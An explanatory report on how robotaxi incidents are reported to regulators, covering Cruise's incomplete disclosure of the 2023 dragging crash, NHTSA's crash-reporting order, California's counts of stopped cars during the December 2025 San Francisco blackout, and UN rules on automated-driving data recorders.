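### What Cruise knew, and what it told each agency

Some of the evidence was available that night. A contractor photographed a trail of blood showing how far the car had moved. According to notes from an internal interview, a remote assistant said that you could "see and hear the bumps", but Cruise did not interview its remote assistants until more than a week later. The full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 am, but the system notified staff only at 6:28 am, after uploading all the other data from the car.

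By then an engineer, Matthew Wood, had worked out from other data that the car had moved with the woman underneath. He posted this at 3:45 am in a chat channel with 77 members, and managers discussed it at two meetings before 8 am. While preparing to brief NHTSA that morning, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the movement the "biggest issue".

Cruise staff decided to play the full video to officials and wait for questions. A poor internet connection interrupted the video in three of the day's meetings, including one with the mayor's office. The table shows what happened with the other agencies.

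| Agency | What it learned on 3 October | When Cruise handed over the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video failed before the second movement, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging | The same afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues driverless permits | Disputed: the DMV says the video ended at the first stop, while most of the Cruise staff present say they played all of it. Nobody mentioned the dragging | 13 October |
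| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services | A phone call that left out the second movement. Cruise says it offered to show the video, and the CPUC's analyst denies this | 19 October |
| San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department | The video played properly, officials asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise said yes | Shown several times during the meeting |

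At the meeting with the city, two Cruise employees seeing the video for the first time immediately noticed that the car moved again, which shows that a clear video could be enough to reveal this. But the outcome also depended on an internet connection and on whether officials knew what to ask.

Cruise's technical language also obscured what had happened. Some Cruise staff recalled telling the DMV that the car had gone to a minimal risk condition. Cruise used the term again in its written answers to the CPUC on 19 October. It wrote that the car had tried to reach this condition by pulling out of its lane, and did not mention the dragging. Both descriptions were accurate, but an official would not have learned from either that someone was under the car. Well into the afternoon of 3 October, Cruise's press team told journalists that the car had stopped completely straight after the impact, although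 senior members of the team knew by then that it had not.

At the time, companies had to send NHTSA a written report within one day and an update on the tenth day. The form called for a description of events before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, and two lawyers and a communications director reviewed it. For the second, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident or the woman. One replied that there was none, referring only to her medical condition, but the paralegal thought the reply also covered the incident, so the second report stated that there were no updates. Cruise first described the dragging in a written crash report to NHTSA on 3 November, after General Motors pressed for it.

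In European aviation, individual pilots and mechanics must report what they know. Cruise's reports depended on one employee finding out what scattered colleagues had seen. If the contractor and the remote assistants had had a similar duty, they might have put their observations on record within days. When Quinn Emanuel tried to contact two of the remote assistants after a round of layoffs, one declined an interview and the other did not reply.

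### The penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because the company had not disclosed the second movement. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would remain stationary after a similar collision. In December it cut about a quarter of its workforce. Cruise never regained permission to run driverless cars in California, and General Motors later stopped funding the company.

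NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty on Cruise for the incomplete reports. It also required Cruise to improve its reporting procedures and to report regularly on its operations for two years. Cruise had reviewed its older reports and added missing details to four, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

In November 2024, Cruise also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors will not pursue the charge if the company meets certain conditions for three years. In the CPUC's separate case, Cruise offered in January 2024 to pay $75,000 and to report more data on collisions and minimal risk conditions.

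It is harder to tell whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. The strongest support for this is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on the first day, about an hour before the incomplete report, which it would probably not have done if it were trying to hide the dragging. But employees recalled hearing that colleagues were relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging, and nobody corrected the record after the meetings.

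Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. The charge concerned only the written report to NHTSA, while Quinn Emanuel's review covered all of Cruise's dealings with officials. The admission probably deserves more weight than the review, which Cruise paid for and which included only Cruise's side, although companies sometimes settle to avoid a trial.

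### What companies must report to NHTSA

Cruise had to report the crash under a standing general order that NHTSA first issued in June 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies to companies that NHTSA names and formally notifies, including vehicle makers, makers of automated driving equipment or software, and operators of automated vehicles.

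The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, and Level 2 systems, which steer, brake and accelerate but require a human driver to pay attention throughout. A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

| Deadline | What makes a crash reportable |
|---|---|
| Five calendar days after the company learns of it | A death, someone taken to hospital for treatment, a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or an air bag deploying. For automated driving systems, also a vehicle being towed away |
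| The 15th of the following month (automated driving systems only) | Other crashes with property damage likely to exceed $1,000, or with less damage if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object |

Under the order, a company is considered to know about a crash as soon as it receives an allegation of one from any source, including a news report or a lawsuit. It cannot wait to verify the facts before reporting. If some information is missing at the deadline, it must send what it has.

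The report includes the vehicle's identification number, the source of the information, whether the system was engaged, the severity of the worst alleged injury, the damage, the vehicle's movement before the crash, whether air bags deployed and what data are available. The company also writes a narrative. If it receives materially new information on any of these points after filing a five-day report, it must send an update by the 15th of the following month.

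Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential as business information: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. For the narrative, they must mark the specific words they want to withhold. Companies must explain the basis for each request, and NHTSA can refuse it. NHTSA may publish everything else. These exceptions can make halts harder to study, because researchers may need the software version to tell that several vehicles had the same fault, and the narrative may contain the only explanation of why a vehicle stopped.

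The maximum fine is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. A more specific form might help as much as a larger fine. Several people at Cruise believed the narrative had to cover only the collision, although the instructions also asked for details of what happened afterwards. A separate question asking whether the vehicle moved again after first stopping would have been harder to misread.

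### The 2025 amendment

Before the amendment, companies had to report serious crashes within one day and update the report on the tenth day. They now have five days to report and need to send an update only if they receive materially new information. The $1,000 threshold also excludes some minor crashes, since any property damage was previously enough to require a report. The law firm Sidley wrote in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that the amendment significantly eased some obligations but kept the order's basic structure, despite speculation that the government would repeal the order.

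Five days would have been more than enough for Cruise, whose engineers understood the second movement within hours. A longer deadline may produce more complete first reports, but it also lets vehicles with a dangerous fault stay on the road for four more days before NHTSA learns of it. The loss of the ten-day update probably matters less, because Cruise's contained nothing new and companies must still report new information.

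The order is due to run until April 2028. In 2026, NHTSA applied to extend its authorisation to collect the reports. Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, supported continued mandatory reporting in its *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

California now requires companies to send crash reports to the DMV in the federal format, and to keep doing so even if the federal requirement ends, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The rule applies to commercial services as well as tests. In 2023, Cruise decided it did not need to send the DMV a written account of the collision because the car was operating under a commercial permit, not a testing one.

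### Halts without a crash

The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. Under this definition, a robotaxi that only stops has not crashed, no matter how long it stays there or what it blocks. The invented cases below all begin with a robotaxi halting in a traffic lane.

| What happens next | Federal report |
|---|---|
| It stands there for two hours and nothing touches it | None |
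| A van runs into the back of it, causing $600 of damage but no injuries, and both vehicles drive away | None |
| The same, with $3,000 of damage | By the 15th of the following month |
| The same, and a passenger goes to hospital | Within five days |
| The same, but the automated system had shut down ten minutes before the van arrived | None |

The order requires a report only if the system was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. If a fault shuts the system down completely more than 30 seconds before a crash, the crash could therefore go unreported, even if the halt led directly to it. A system that remains on while the car is stopped would presumably count as engaged, but the order is unclear on this.

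A company must also report a crash between other vehicles if its own vehicle contributed to it, or if someone alleges that it did. For example, if a robotaxi brakes abruptly and causes two cars behind it to collide, the company might have to report the crash even if neither car touches the robotaxi. But the order would not require any reports if a hundred robotaxis stalled in an American city, as they did in Wuhan, and nothing hit them or crashed because of them.

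NHTSA can still investigate events that are not crashes, and may open a defect investigation based on any information it has, but it has to learn of these events from sources other than crash reports. In October 2023, it opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, citing four incidents. Cruise had reported two of them, and the other two had appeared only on social media. In 2026, California began requiring reports of certain immobilised driverless cars, whether or not they have crashed.

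### What the published crash data can show

NHTSA publishes the reports, except for confidential information. According to the California State Assembly's briefing of June 2026, companies testing or operating automated vehicles had reported 927 crashes in the previous 12 months. Since 2021, they had reported two deaths and 218 crashes with injuries, of which 183 were minor and seven serious. California accounted for 1,352 of all reported crashes, Arizona for 435 and Texas for 237.

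The data are useful for finding individual crashes and recurring patterns. If several of a company's cars hit the same kind of object, or other drivers repeatedly rear-end them, NHTSA can ask why. Researchers can also see where crashes happen and how severe the reported injuries are.

The crash totals do not show how dangerous the cars are, because the order does not require companies to report how far their fleets drive. California has more crashes than Arizona, but it may also have more automated driving. NHTSA did obtain mileage from Cruise, because the consent order required the company to report its vehicles and mileage by postal area. Without mileage from every company, crash rates cannot be compared, and a rise in crashes may only mean that more robotaxis are on the road. Comparisons over time are also unreliable, because the amendment changed which crashes count, starting in June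 2025.

The totals are also hard to compare with police figures for human drivers, because companies must report some crashes that cause very little damage, which two human drivers might settle without calling the police. A report does not mean that the automated vehicle was at fault. For example, the Nissan caused the first collision on 2 October, but the event still belongs in the data as a crash involving a Cruise car.

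Some of the entries are wrong or incomplete. NHTSA warns that under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes classified Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa, and it has been working with them on corrections. Reports may also contain unconfirmed allegations, and two companies may report the same crash if they have different information about it. For a month, Cruise's reports described a collision with a pedestrian but left out the dragging, so a reader would not have known to ask why the car had moved again.

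## California's count of stopped robotaxis and the blackout of December 2025

A robotaxi that blocks a street for an hour without touching anything does not appear in the federal crash data. California counts such halts in two ways. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) counts stoppage events, in which a car stands for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. In April 2026, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted a different measure, vehicle immobilization, which covers only cars that stop in a traffic lane and that somebody has to retrieve or drive away. For one evening in San Francisco, the two definitions would give totals that differ by a factor of about 25.

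### The evening of 20 December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark, and the city's emergency managers advised residents to stay at home. 829 Waymo robotaxis drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

In written answers to the CPUC, Waymo (2026) explained how some of its cars stopped. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. This usually takes little time, and Waymo reported no notable trouble at dark lights during the first hours of the blackout. At about 5 pm, however, requests rose far above normal, the assistants fell behind, and cars waited at junctions for answers.

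Waits grow long even when requests arrive only slightly faster than the assistants can answer them. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the assistants can answer ten requests a minute and twelve arrive. The queue grows by two a minute, so after half an hour 60 cars are waiting, and the next car to join will stay stopped for six minutes. The British trains that shut down in the power disturbance of 2019 had a similar weakness, because many of them needed a technician at the same time.

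Waymo started recalling some of its cars to the depot at about 3 pm because its own buildings had lost power. It suspended service at about 5:55 pm, nearly an hour after the backlog began, and hurried to park its cars or call them back.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency prepared with the city's police, fire department and emergency managers, reports 42 separate incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. A quarter of the incidents involved more than one automated vehicle. In seven incidents, a stationary Waymo car blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes.

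The public made most of these reports, 32 through the city's general helpline and seven through 911. Fire department leaders and transit operators made three each. These figures add up to 45, presumably because some incidents were reported through more than one route. The true number was probably higher, since transit staff prioritized running the service over writing reports.

Fire department records describe three cases in more detail. The first occurred at 2:20 pm, well before the backlog. The first crew to reach the substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for other crews.

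At 5:14 pm, dispatchers sent an ambulance to an address near Natoma and 7th Streets, and a disabled Waymo car blocked its way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA did not report what happened to the patient.

At 5:32 pm, dispatchers sent crews to a fire near Grant Avenue and told the robotaxi companies to keep their cars away. One crew then found a Waymo car blocking the whole street. A dispatcher called the hotline and was still on hold at 5:53, 21 minutes after the first warning.

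Between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold, including a 53-minute wait by one employee. Meanwhile, 911 operators were handling about 40% more calls than on an average day. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly. SFMTA says the hotline had also failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers had to call five times and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor texted.

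The two accounts differ on how many cars emergency workers moved by hand. Waymo knew of two, whereas the city's records show at least four automated vehicles. Waymo added that it could not speculate about what the emergency services had experienced. The city acknowledged that it often could not separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the blackout itself. The ambulance delay is the clearest evidence of harm to an emergency response, because the record links it to a particular car and gives its length.

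California has since tightened the rules on contact with emergency services. Since 1 July 2026, the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* has required companies with commercial driverless cars to certify that trained staff answer hotline calls within 30 seconds. The staff must know the car's situation and be able to immobilise it, move it as an emergency official directs, or let the official move it. Within two minutes of an official's warning, the company must also direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. On Grant Avenue, the two-minute rule would have required an instruction by 5:34 pm. That instruction might not have freed a car that was already stuck, and a company could answer every call on time without having anyone available to fetch the car.

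### What 1,593 stops add up to

Waymo's cars logged 1,593 stoppages in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. That is an average of about 1.9 for each of the 829 cars, although some may have stopped many times and others not at all.

According to Waymo, over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and the rest ended with manual retrieval. The upper bound for retrievals is therefore

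0.04 × 1,593 = 63.7

SFMTA rounds this to 64, but "over 96%" means that at most 63 cars were retrieved. The number was at least 48, assuming Waymo would have written "over 97%" if that were true. Waymo pointed out that some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the flow of traffic.

Since a stoppage event lasts at least two minutes, the stoppages lasted at least 3,186 minutes in total, or 53 hours. The real total was probably much higher, but nobody outside Waymo and the CPUC can calculate it. The CPUC had asked how long the stoppages lasted before anyone took corrective action, and whether the cars had passengers. Waymo gave no durations or passenger numbers. It said it generally tells passengers to stay seated with their seat belts on, but leaves them free to get out if they think it best.

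Waymo also objects to reading the 1,593 stops as a measure of its effect on traffic. Some had nothing to do with dark traffic lights, and the total may include cars that were queuing to merge or waiting behind another stopped vehicle. Waymo had raised a related problem in 2024, when the CPUC adopted the definition. A remote assistant may help a car that would have moved on anyway, and only an expert reviewing the stop can judge whether the car needed help.

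This objection is reasonable, because a computer can easily measure 120 seconds but cannot easily establish that a car "cannot proceed". But Waymo could show how much it matters by publishing the number of stoppage events on an ordinary Saturday. Routine traffic would explain most of the 1,593 events if the same area usually has 1,200, but few of them if it usually has 100. SFMTA made this comparison for its own incidents, and the increase from six to 42 is more informative than the 42 alone.

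The city's 42 incidents equal less than 3% of the stops the cars logged. Many of the other stops may not have caused anyone trouble, but some must have gone unreported because people had more urgent concerns during the blackout. Bystander reports are therefore a poor substitute for the fleet's own log.

Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, which should let staff act sooner than 55 minutes into a backlog. Staff can also now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This shortens the queue by removing some human checks at dark junctions, so its safety depends on how well the cars handle those junctions without help. Waymo says the cars handled them without help in the vast majority of cases on 20 December but gave no figures.

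### Why the DMV dropped disengagement reports

Four months after the blackout, the DMV replaced its main measure of how test vehicles perform. Companies had been reporting every disengagement, when a test car left autonomous mode because its software failed or the safety driver took over as a precaution. The DMV published the results once a year. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) covers the twelve months to November 2025.

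Disengagements are easy to count, but the counts are hard to interpret because they depend on when companies tell their safety drivers to take over. A company that tells drivers to take over near every school may report ten times as many disengagements as one that tells them to wait until something goes wrong, even if the first company's software is better. Companies that want a low number also have a reason to discourage their drivers from taking over, and regulators should avoid creating that incentive. The measure doesn't apply to driverless cars, since nobody is on board to take over.

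The DMV's first draft of the new rules, published in April 2025, still included disengagement reports. The industry opposed them. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, it argued that disengagements, system failures and immobilizations all describe a car whose automated system stops driving, but that disengagements are the least connected with safety because many are routine. The DMV agreed and dropped the reports.

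The table shows what California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and the rules for commercial services require instead.

| Report | What triggers it | Test vehicles | Commercial services |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | A person in the driver's seat takes over because a malfunction keeps the automated system from driving reliably | Monthly | Quarterly, for cars that need a person ready to take over |
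| Vehicle immobilization | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and needs retrieval or a human driver | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, which cuts the speed by 3 m/s or more, where the speed limit is at least 35 mph | Monthly | No regular report, but applicants for a permit must list the previous year's events |
| Distance driven | Driving in autonomous mode on public roads | Monthly | Quarterly |

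For system failures, companies report the time, place and cause. They choose the cause from categories such as software, hardware, weather, other road users and loss of communication, and describe what happened in words a non-technical reader can follow. They must report a failure even if a simulation suggests that no crash would have resulted, but they still decide what counts as a malfunction. If the software works as designed but misjudges a cyclist, and the driver brakes in time, a company might argue that nothing malfunctioned.

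The definition of hard braking is more objective. At exactly 5 m/s², a car needs 0.6 seconds to lose 3 m/s (about 7 miles per hour), so a brief touch of the brakes does not count. Companies must also report what the system identified as the reason for braking, and "no recognized object" is one of the options. A cluster of such entries could reveal cars that brake for things that are not there, perhaps long before another driver runs into one.

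The DMV limited these reports to faster roads because unexpected braking is more dangerous there, and because it did not want reports of harmless manoeuvres to mislead the public. The limit probably excludes many of the streets where robotaxis meet pedestrians. After industry comments, the DMV also dropped a requirement to explain what caused each braking event. Those explanations would have required manual review.

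European aviation authorities collect reports of harmless events too and score them for risk afterwards. The DMV instead excludes routine events from reporting, which saves work but also leaves out some near misses. Its decision still seems right for disengagements, because their number depends too heavily on each company's instructions to its drivers to support comparisons. The reports of distance driven are a clear improvement because they make it possible to calculate rates, which the federal crash data do not.

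### What an immobilization report contains

The California DMV counts a vehicle immobilization when a car operating without a driver stops in an active travel lane on a public road, cannot continue driving itself, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. The definition sets no minimum duration. Section 227.58 of the DMV's testing rules lists 11 items to report for each event, and commercial services report the same items.

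| | What the company enters |
|---|---|
| 1 | Date and time |
| 2 | Latitude and longitude, to four decimal places |
| 3 | The 17-character vehicle identification number |
| 4 | The speed limit of the road, in metres per second |
| 5 | How many minutes the car stood before a person at the scene or a remote driver drove it |
| 6 | What the company tried first: the automated system, remote assistance or something else |
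| 7 | How the car left the lane: a test driver, remote driver, first responder or company employee drove it, a remote assistant's command moved it, a truck towed it, or something else |
| 8 | Whether it was blocking an active emergency vehicle or a police or fire station |
| 9 | Whether it was interfering with the scene of an active emergency |
| 10 | Whether it had stopped on rail tracks |
| 11 | Whether several of the company's cars were immobilised at the same time and blocking a lane within 50 metres of each other |

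Companies with permits for driverless testing must send the report by the first business day on or after the 15th of the following month. Commercial services report on the last day of March, June, September and December. A company must report even if it had no immobilizations, which lets the DMV distinguish a period without any from a missing report. Makers of privately owned cars may leave out the time, the place and the identification number.

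Coordinates with four decimal places locate a car in San Francisco to within about ten metres, which is enough to identify the junction but not always the lane. Items 8 to 10 cover the consequences that matter most to a city. A report on the car that held up the ambulance would have included item 8 if the stop met the definition.

None of the 11 items on the list is the cause of the stop. A company must explain why its system failed if a safety driver takes over, but the list doesn't require it to explain why an empty car blocked a road. The California DMV's spreadsheet template has a narrative column where a company could give the cause. Without fixed categories, though, one company may write "vehicle stopped" and another may give a full account of a failed sensor.

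The report also omits the software version and the state of shared services such as the mobile network or the remote assistants. The 50-metre rule identifies a cluster at one junction but not a fleet that stops all over a city. An analyst would have to find that pattern by comparing times and places, then ask the company what the cars had in common.

The DMV can send a company a notice demanding information about almost any incident, including the software version, video and contributing factors. A credible report from the public is enough to justify a notice. But the company can only provide data it has kept. Companies must store the 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision and preserve them for three years. The section on immobilizations has no such requirement, so the data from a halt without a collision may be gone by the time someone reads the quarterly report and asks for them.

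During drafting, the DMV also dropped a useful proposal that applicants for a driverless testing permit state how many people they have to retrieve stopped cars, where those people are and how quickly they respond. Companies had objected that this information changes with conditions. That is a reasonable objection, but a city that expects dozens of cars to need retrieving at once would want at least a minimum figure.

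### One evening, two counts

The DMV's rules were not yet in force during the blackout, but Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of the number of immobilizations under them. The CPUC's measure counts 1,593 stops. At least 1,530 of those ended with the car driving on by itself, so they would not be immobilizations. That leaves at most 63, less any stops by cars parked out of traffic. The number might be slightly higher if somebody drove a car away within two minutes, because the CPUC's measure leaves out stops that short.

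The invented cases below show where the definitions diverge.

| What happens | Stoppage event | Vehicle immobilization |
|---|---|---|
| A car waits 90 seconds at a dark light for a remote assistant, then drives on | No | No |
| A car waits 40 minutes in a lane for a remote assistant, then drives on | Yes | No |
| A car waits 40 minutes in a lane until a firefighter drives it away | Yes | Yes |
| A car breaks down at the kerb, out of traffic, and staff fetch it an hour later | Yes | No |
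| A car breaks down in a lane, and an employee who happens to be nearby drives it away after 100 seconds | No | Yes |
| A car waits five minutes behind a stalled lorry and continues without help | No, but a company's count may include it | No |

The second case is the most troubling because a car can hold up an ambulance for 40 minutes and never appear in the DMV's data if a remote assistant eventually confirms that it may go. Neither Waymo nor the city has said how the car near Natoma Street finally moved. If an assistant cleared it to go, the best-documented harm of the evening would not count as an immobilization.

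The rules are also ambiguous about whether to count cars that a remote assistant got moving again. Companies can answer item 7 by saying that a remote assistant's command moved the car. But the definition requires that the car need retrieval or a human driver, and the DMV does not consider remote assistants to be drivers. One company may therefore report cars that an assistant freed with a new route, while another leaves them out. If the DMV went further and counted every car that needed an assistant's confirmation, the total for the blackout could rise from a few dozen to more than a thousand.

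Immobilizations measure how often a company has to send someone, which is a good indicator of serious failures and hard to dispute. Stoppage events measure how much a fleet depends on remote help. They would have given the earlier warning on 20 December, because cars were waiting for answers long before most of the retrievals could have happened. A company that recorded every stop of two minutes or more in a traffic lane, with its duration and what ended it, could supply most of both counts from one log. A city could then pick its own threshold, such as ten minutes on an ordinary street and two outside a fire station.

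### The dispute over stoppage data

Companies send the CPUC details of stoppage events every quarter, but Waymo claims its data are confidential. It repeated the claim at a hearing on 9 January 2026, but published its figures for the blackout on 30 January. Waymo said this disclosure was voluntary, was limited to this instance, and did not waive its confidentiality claims about the quarterly reports.

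San Francisco therefore knows how many stops there were but not where they happened or how long they lasted. SFMTA argues that these are basic facts about public roads that emergency planners need. For instance, they might show that cars often get stuck near a hospital, or that a depot is too close to a fire station. The agency asked the CPUC to reject the confidentiality claims as soon as possible and to draw up a list of data that are public by default. Otherwise it expects a repeat of the legal battles over data from ride-hailing companies, which have gone on for more than a decade.

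Waymo argues that the count includes routine stops, but that is a better reason to publish it with an explanation than to keep it secret. SFMTA proposes that city staff and the companies review the stops together, which would also address Waymo's point that only experts can interpret them. Better arguments for confidentiality may be that exact times and places could show competitors where a fleet is busy and, in some cases, reveal where a passenger was going.

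Those concerns apply mainly to detailed data, so the CPUC could publish the number, duration and neighbourhood of stops and give exact locations only to emergency agencies. SFMTA has made a similar proposal, that companies disclose the number, duration and location of stops to local authorities that request them.

SFMTA and Waymo also disagree about what should happen next. SFMTA wants the state to require emergency plans scaled to the size of each fleet, and joint exercises to test them. It argues that cooperation should be compulsory because companies cooperate best while they are waiting for a permit. Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's current rule-making to address, and pointed to the improvements it had already made. Waymo's alert for dark traffic lights should help in the next blackout, but it may be of little use in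 an earthquake or a mobile network failure, when cars would stop for different reasons. Joint exercises are an easy way to test how the cars would cope in those emergencies.

The same dispute could arise over the DMV's data. The DMV's new rules protect trade secrets and other confidential business information in the data that companies submit. A company would have trouble claiming that a car's location is secret when hundreds of people have driven around it, but it might try to withhold the narrative, which is the only place where the cause would be recorded.

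### Later fleet-wide stops and the first reports

Neither of California's measures was designed for a single event that stops a whole fleet, and more such events happened in 2026. Under California's definitions, the halts of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan would have been stoppage events if the cars could not proceed without help, and immobilizations if staff had to fetch them from traffic lanes. A company could have reported them as a hundred separate lines in a spreadsheet, and for a commercial service the report might have been due months later. The DMV would learn more about such an event by demanding information immediately.

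The Waymo cars that got stuck in San Francisco after the 4 July fireworks would be a good first test of the new reports. Any car with a flat battery that a tow truck removed from a traffic lane meets the definition of an immobilization. If Waymo reports these cars properly, the entries should show how long each one was stopped and that it was towed. The reports should leave out the dozens of others that only sat in the traffic jam and later drove away, although they may have looked the same on the street.

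The California State Assembly dates the rules to 28 April 2026, which determines when reporting starts. For commercial services, the first report covers July to September, the first full calendar quarter after the rules took effect. Its listed date is 30 September, the last day of that quarter, so it is unclear how a company should report a car that stops that evening. For test vehicles, the duty to report began 120 days after the rules took effect, which is 26 August if they took effect on 28 April. The first quarterly reports will therefore include the fireworks but not the blackout.

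The DMV also gained the power to limit a company's number of cars, area or hours of operation instead of suspending it altogether. It can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, which means a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. In November 2026, it barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the United States (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It had been driving on them in five of its 13 operating areas. The withdrawal affected far more of the country than the blackout did, but neither count would include it because the cars did not get stuck.

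## Automated vehicles under UN and British law

United Nations rules require the car itself to record when it began to stop, whereas California's authorities learn about most stopped robotaxis from the companies that run them. The rules now in force cover lane-keeping systems in ordinary cars, and broader rules for driverless vehicles should follow in early 2027.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to systems that steer, brake and accelerate for long periods without the driver's help, at up to 130 kilometres per hour. Drivers may use them only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. When the system cannot continue, it issues a transition demand, a signal for the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, or if the system or the car has a severe failure, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which can end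 in a stop.

### What a lane-keeping car records

Every car with such a system must have a data storage system for automated driving, known as a DSSAD. It stores short entries, not continuous measurements. The events that require an entry include:

- the driver switching the system on or off, or overriding it
- a transition demand
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre to avoid a collision
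- a collision that the car detects
- the start of a minimum risk manoeuvre
- a severe failure of the system, or of the car itself, such as a loss of power or brakes

The recorder also logs lane changes, but it need not keep most of those entries unless a collision, an emergency manoeuvre or an abandoned lane change follows within 30 seconds.

Each entry has a date, a time accurate to within one second and, for some events, a reason from a fixed list. If several entries have the same time, their order must still be clear. It must also be clear which software the car was running at the time of each entry. This avoids a weakness of the draft standard for robot recorders, in which an update could make an earlier halt look as if it happened under the new software.

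In the invented example below, a car runs into fog and its driver ignores the request to take over.

| Time | Entry | Reason stored |
|---|---|---|
| 08:14:02 | System switched on | None |
| 08:31:40 | Transition demand | Unplanned event |
| 08:31:50 | Minimum risk manoeuvre begins | None |
| 09:10:30 | System switched on | None |

An investigator could see that the car asked for help and began its manoeuvre ten seconds later. The regulation lists no reasons for the manoeuvre itself, so the investigator has to infer the cause from the entry before it. The category "unplanned event" includes bad weather, road works, missing lane markings, an approaching emergency vehicle and a load that has fallen off a lorry, all of which would leave the same record.

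The regulation requires no entry for the car's position, the moment it stops or the moment it drives off again. The car in the example could have stood in a traffic lane for one minute or half an hour, and the entries wouldn't show whether the stop met either of California's definitions. A recorder of this kind in the Cruise robotaxi might have recorded a collision followed by a minimum risk manoeuvre, but not that the car had dragged a woman. That is close to the accurate but misleading description Cruise gave officials. Manufacturers may record more than the regulation requires.

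The regulation also sets no storage capacity. The manufacturer only has to document how much the recorder can hold, and new entries replace the oldest once it is full. According to a footnote, the responsible UN working party was considering a minimum of 2,500 time-stamped entries, to cover about six months of use. That is roughly 14 entries a day, which seems enough for a commuter but not for someone who drives on motorways all day. Either way, the record of a halt would usually last for weeks, far longer than a cockpit voice recording.

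National law determines how long the data must remain available and to whom. Before approving a lane-keeping car for Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency, the government's approval body, asks the manufacturer to explain how to download the data and how long the car keeps them (*Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*). The UN regulation requires the data to be readable through the diagnostic socket that garages use, even if the car has lost its main power supply. The data must also survive an impact as severe as those in the UN's standard crash tests, and the recorder must be protected against tampering.

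### Flags and crash data

Many cars also have an older kind of event recorder, which saves data when they crash. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, explain that it typically saves data only if the crash is severe enough to set off the air bags, so it may save nothing when the car hits a pedestrian or a cyclist. Chen and Hynd work for TRL, a transport research company that advised the British government on what future recorders should store.

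The crash recorder holds recent measurements in temporary memory, constantly updating them, and saves them when triggered. According to the text of UN Regulation 160 on EUR-Lex, it must note any sensor failure, so that an investigator does not mistake missing data for a normal reading. The crash recorder can show how fast the car was going and how hard it hit something, while the DSSAD can show whether a person or the system was driving. If a car stops in a lane and nothing hits it, there will usually be entries in the DSSAD but none in the crash recorder.

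After a crash, investigators can download both sets of data together, including the DSSAD entries from the 30 seconds before the trigger. If national law requires it, this combined download leaves out the date, the time and anything that identifies the vehicle or its owner, and gives times only as seconds before the trigger. This protects drivers and is enough for studying a single crash. But if a network failure stopped 50 cars at once and other vehicles ran into them, the downloads would not show that the crashes had happened at the same moment.

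The DSSAD is mainly meant to monitor safety and identify when the automated system is in control, according to UN meeting reports on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The working party accepted that the data could also help settle liability but did not make this a primary goal. The two uses are hard to separate. Chen and Hynd point out that a record showing that the system was driving could make the company behind it legally liable and clear the person in the car.

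### The new global rules

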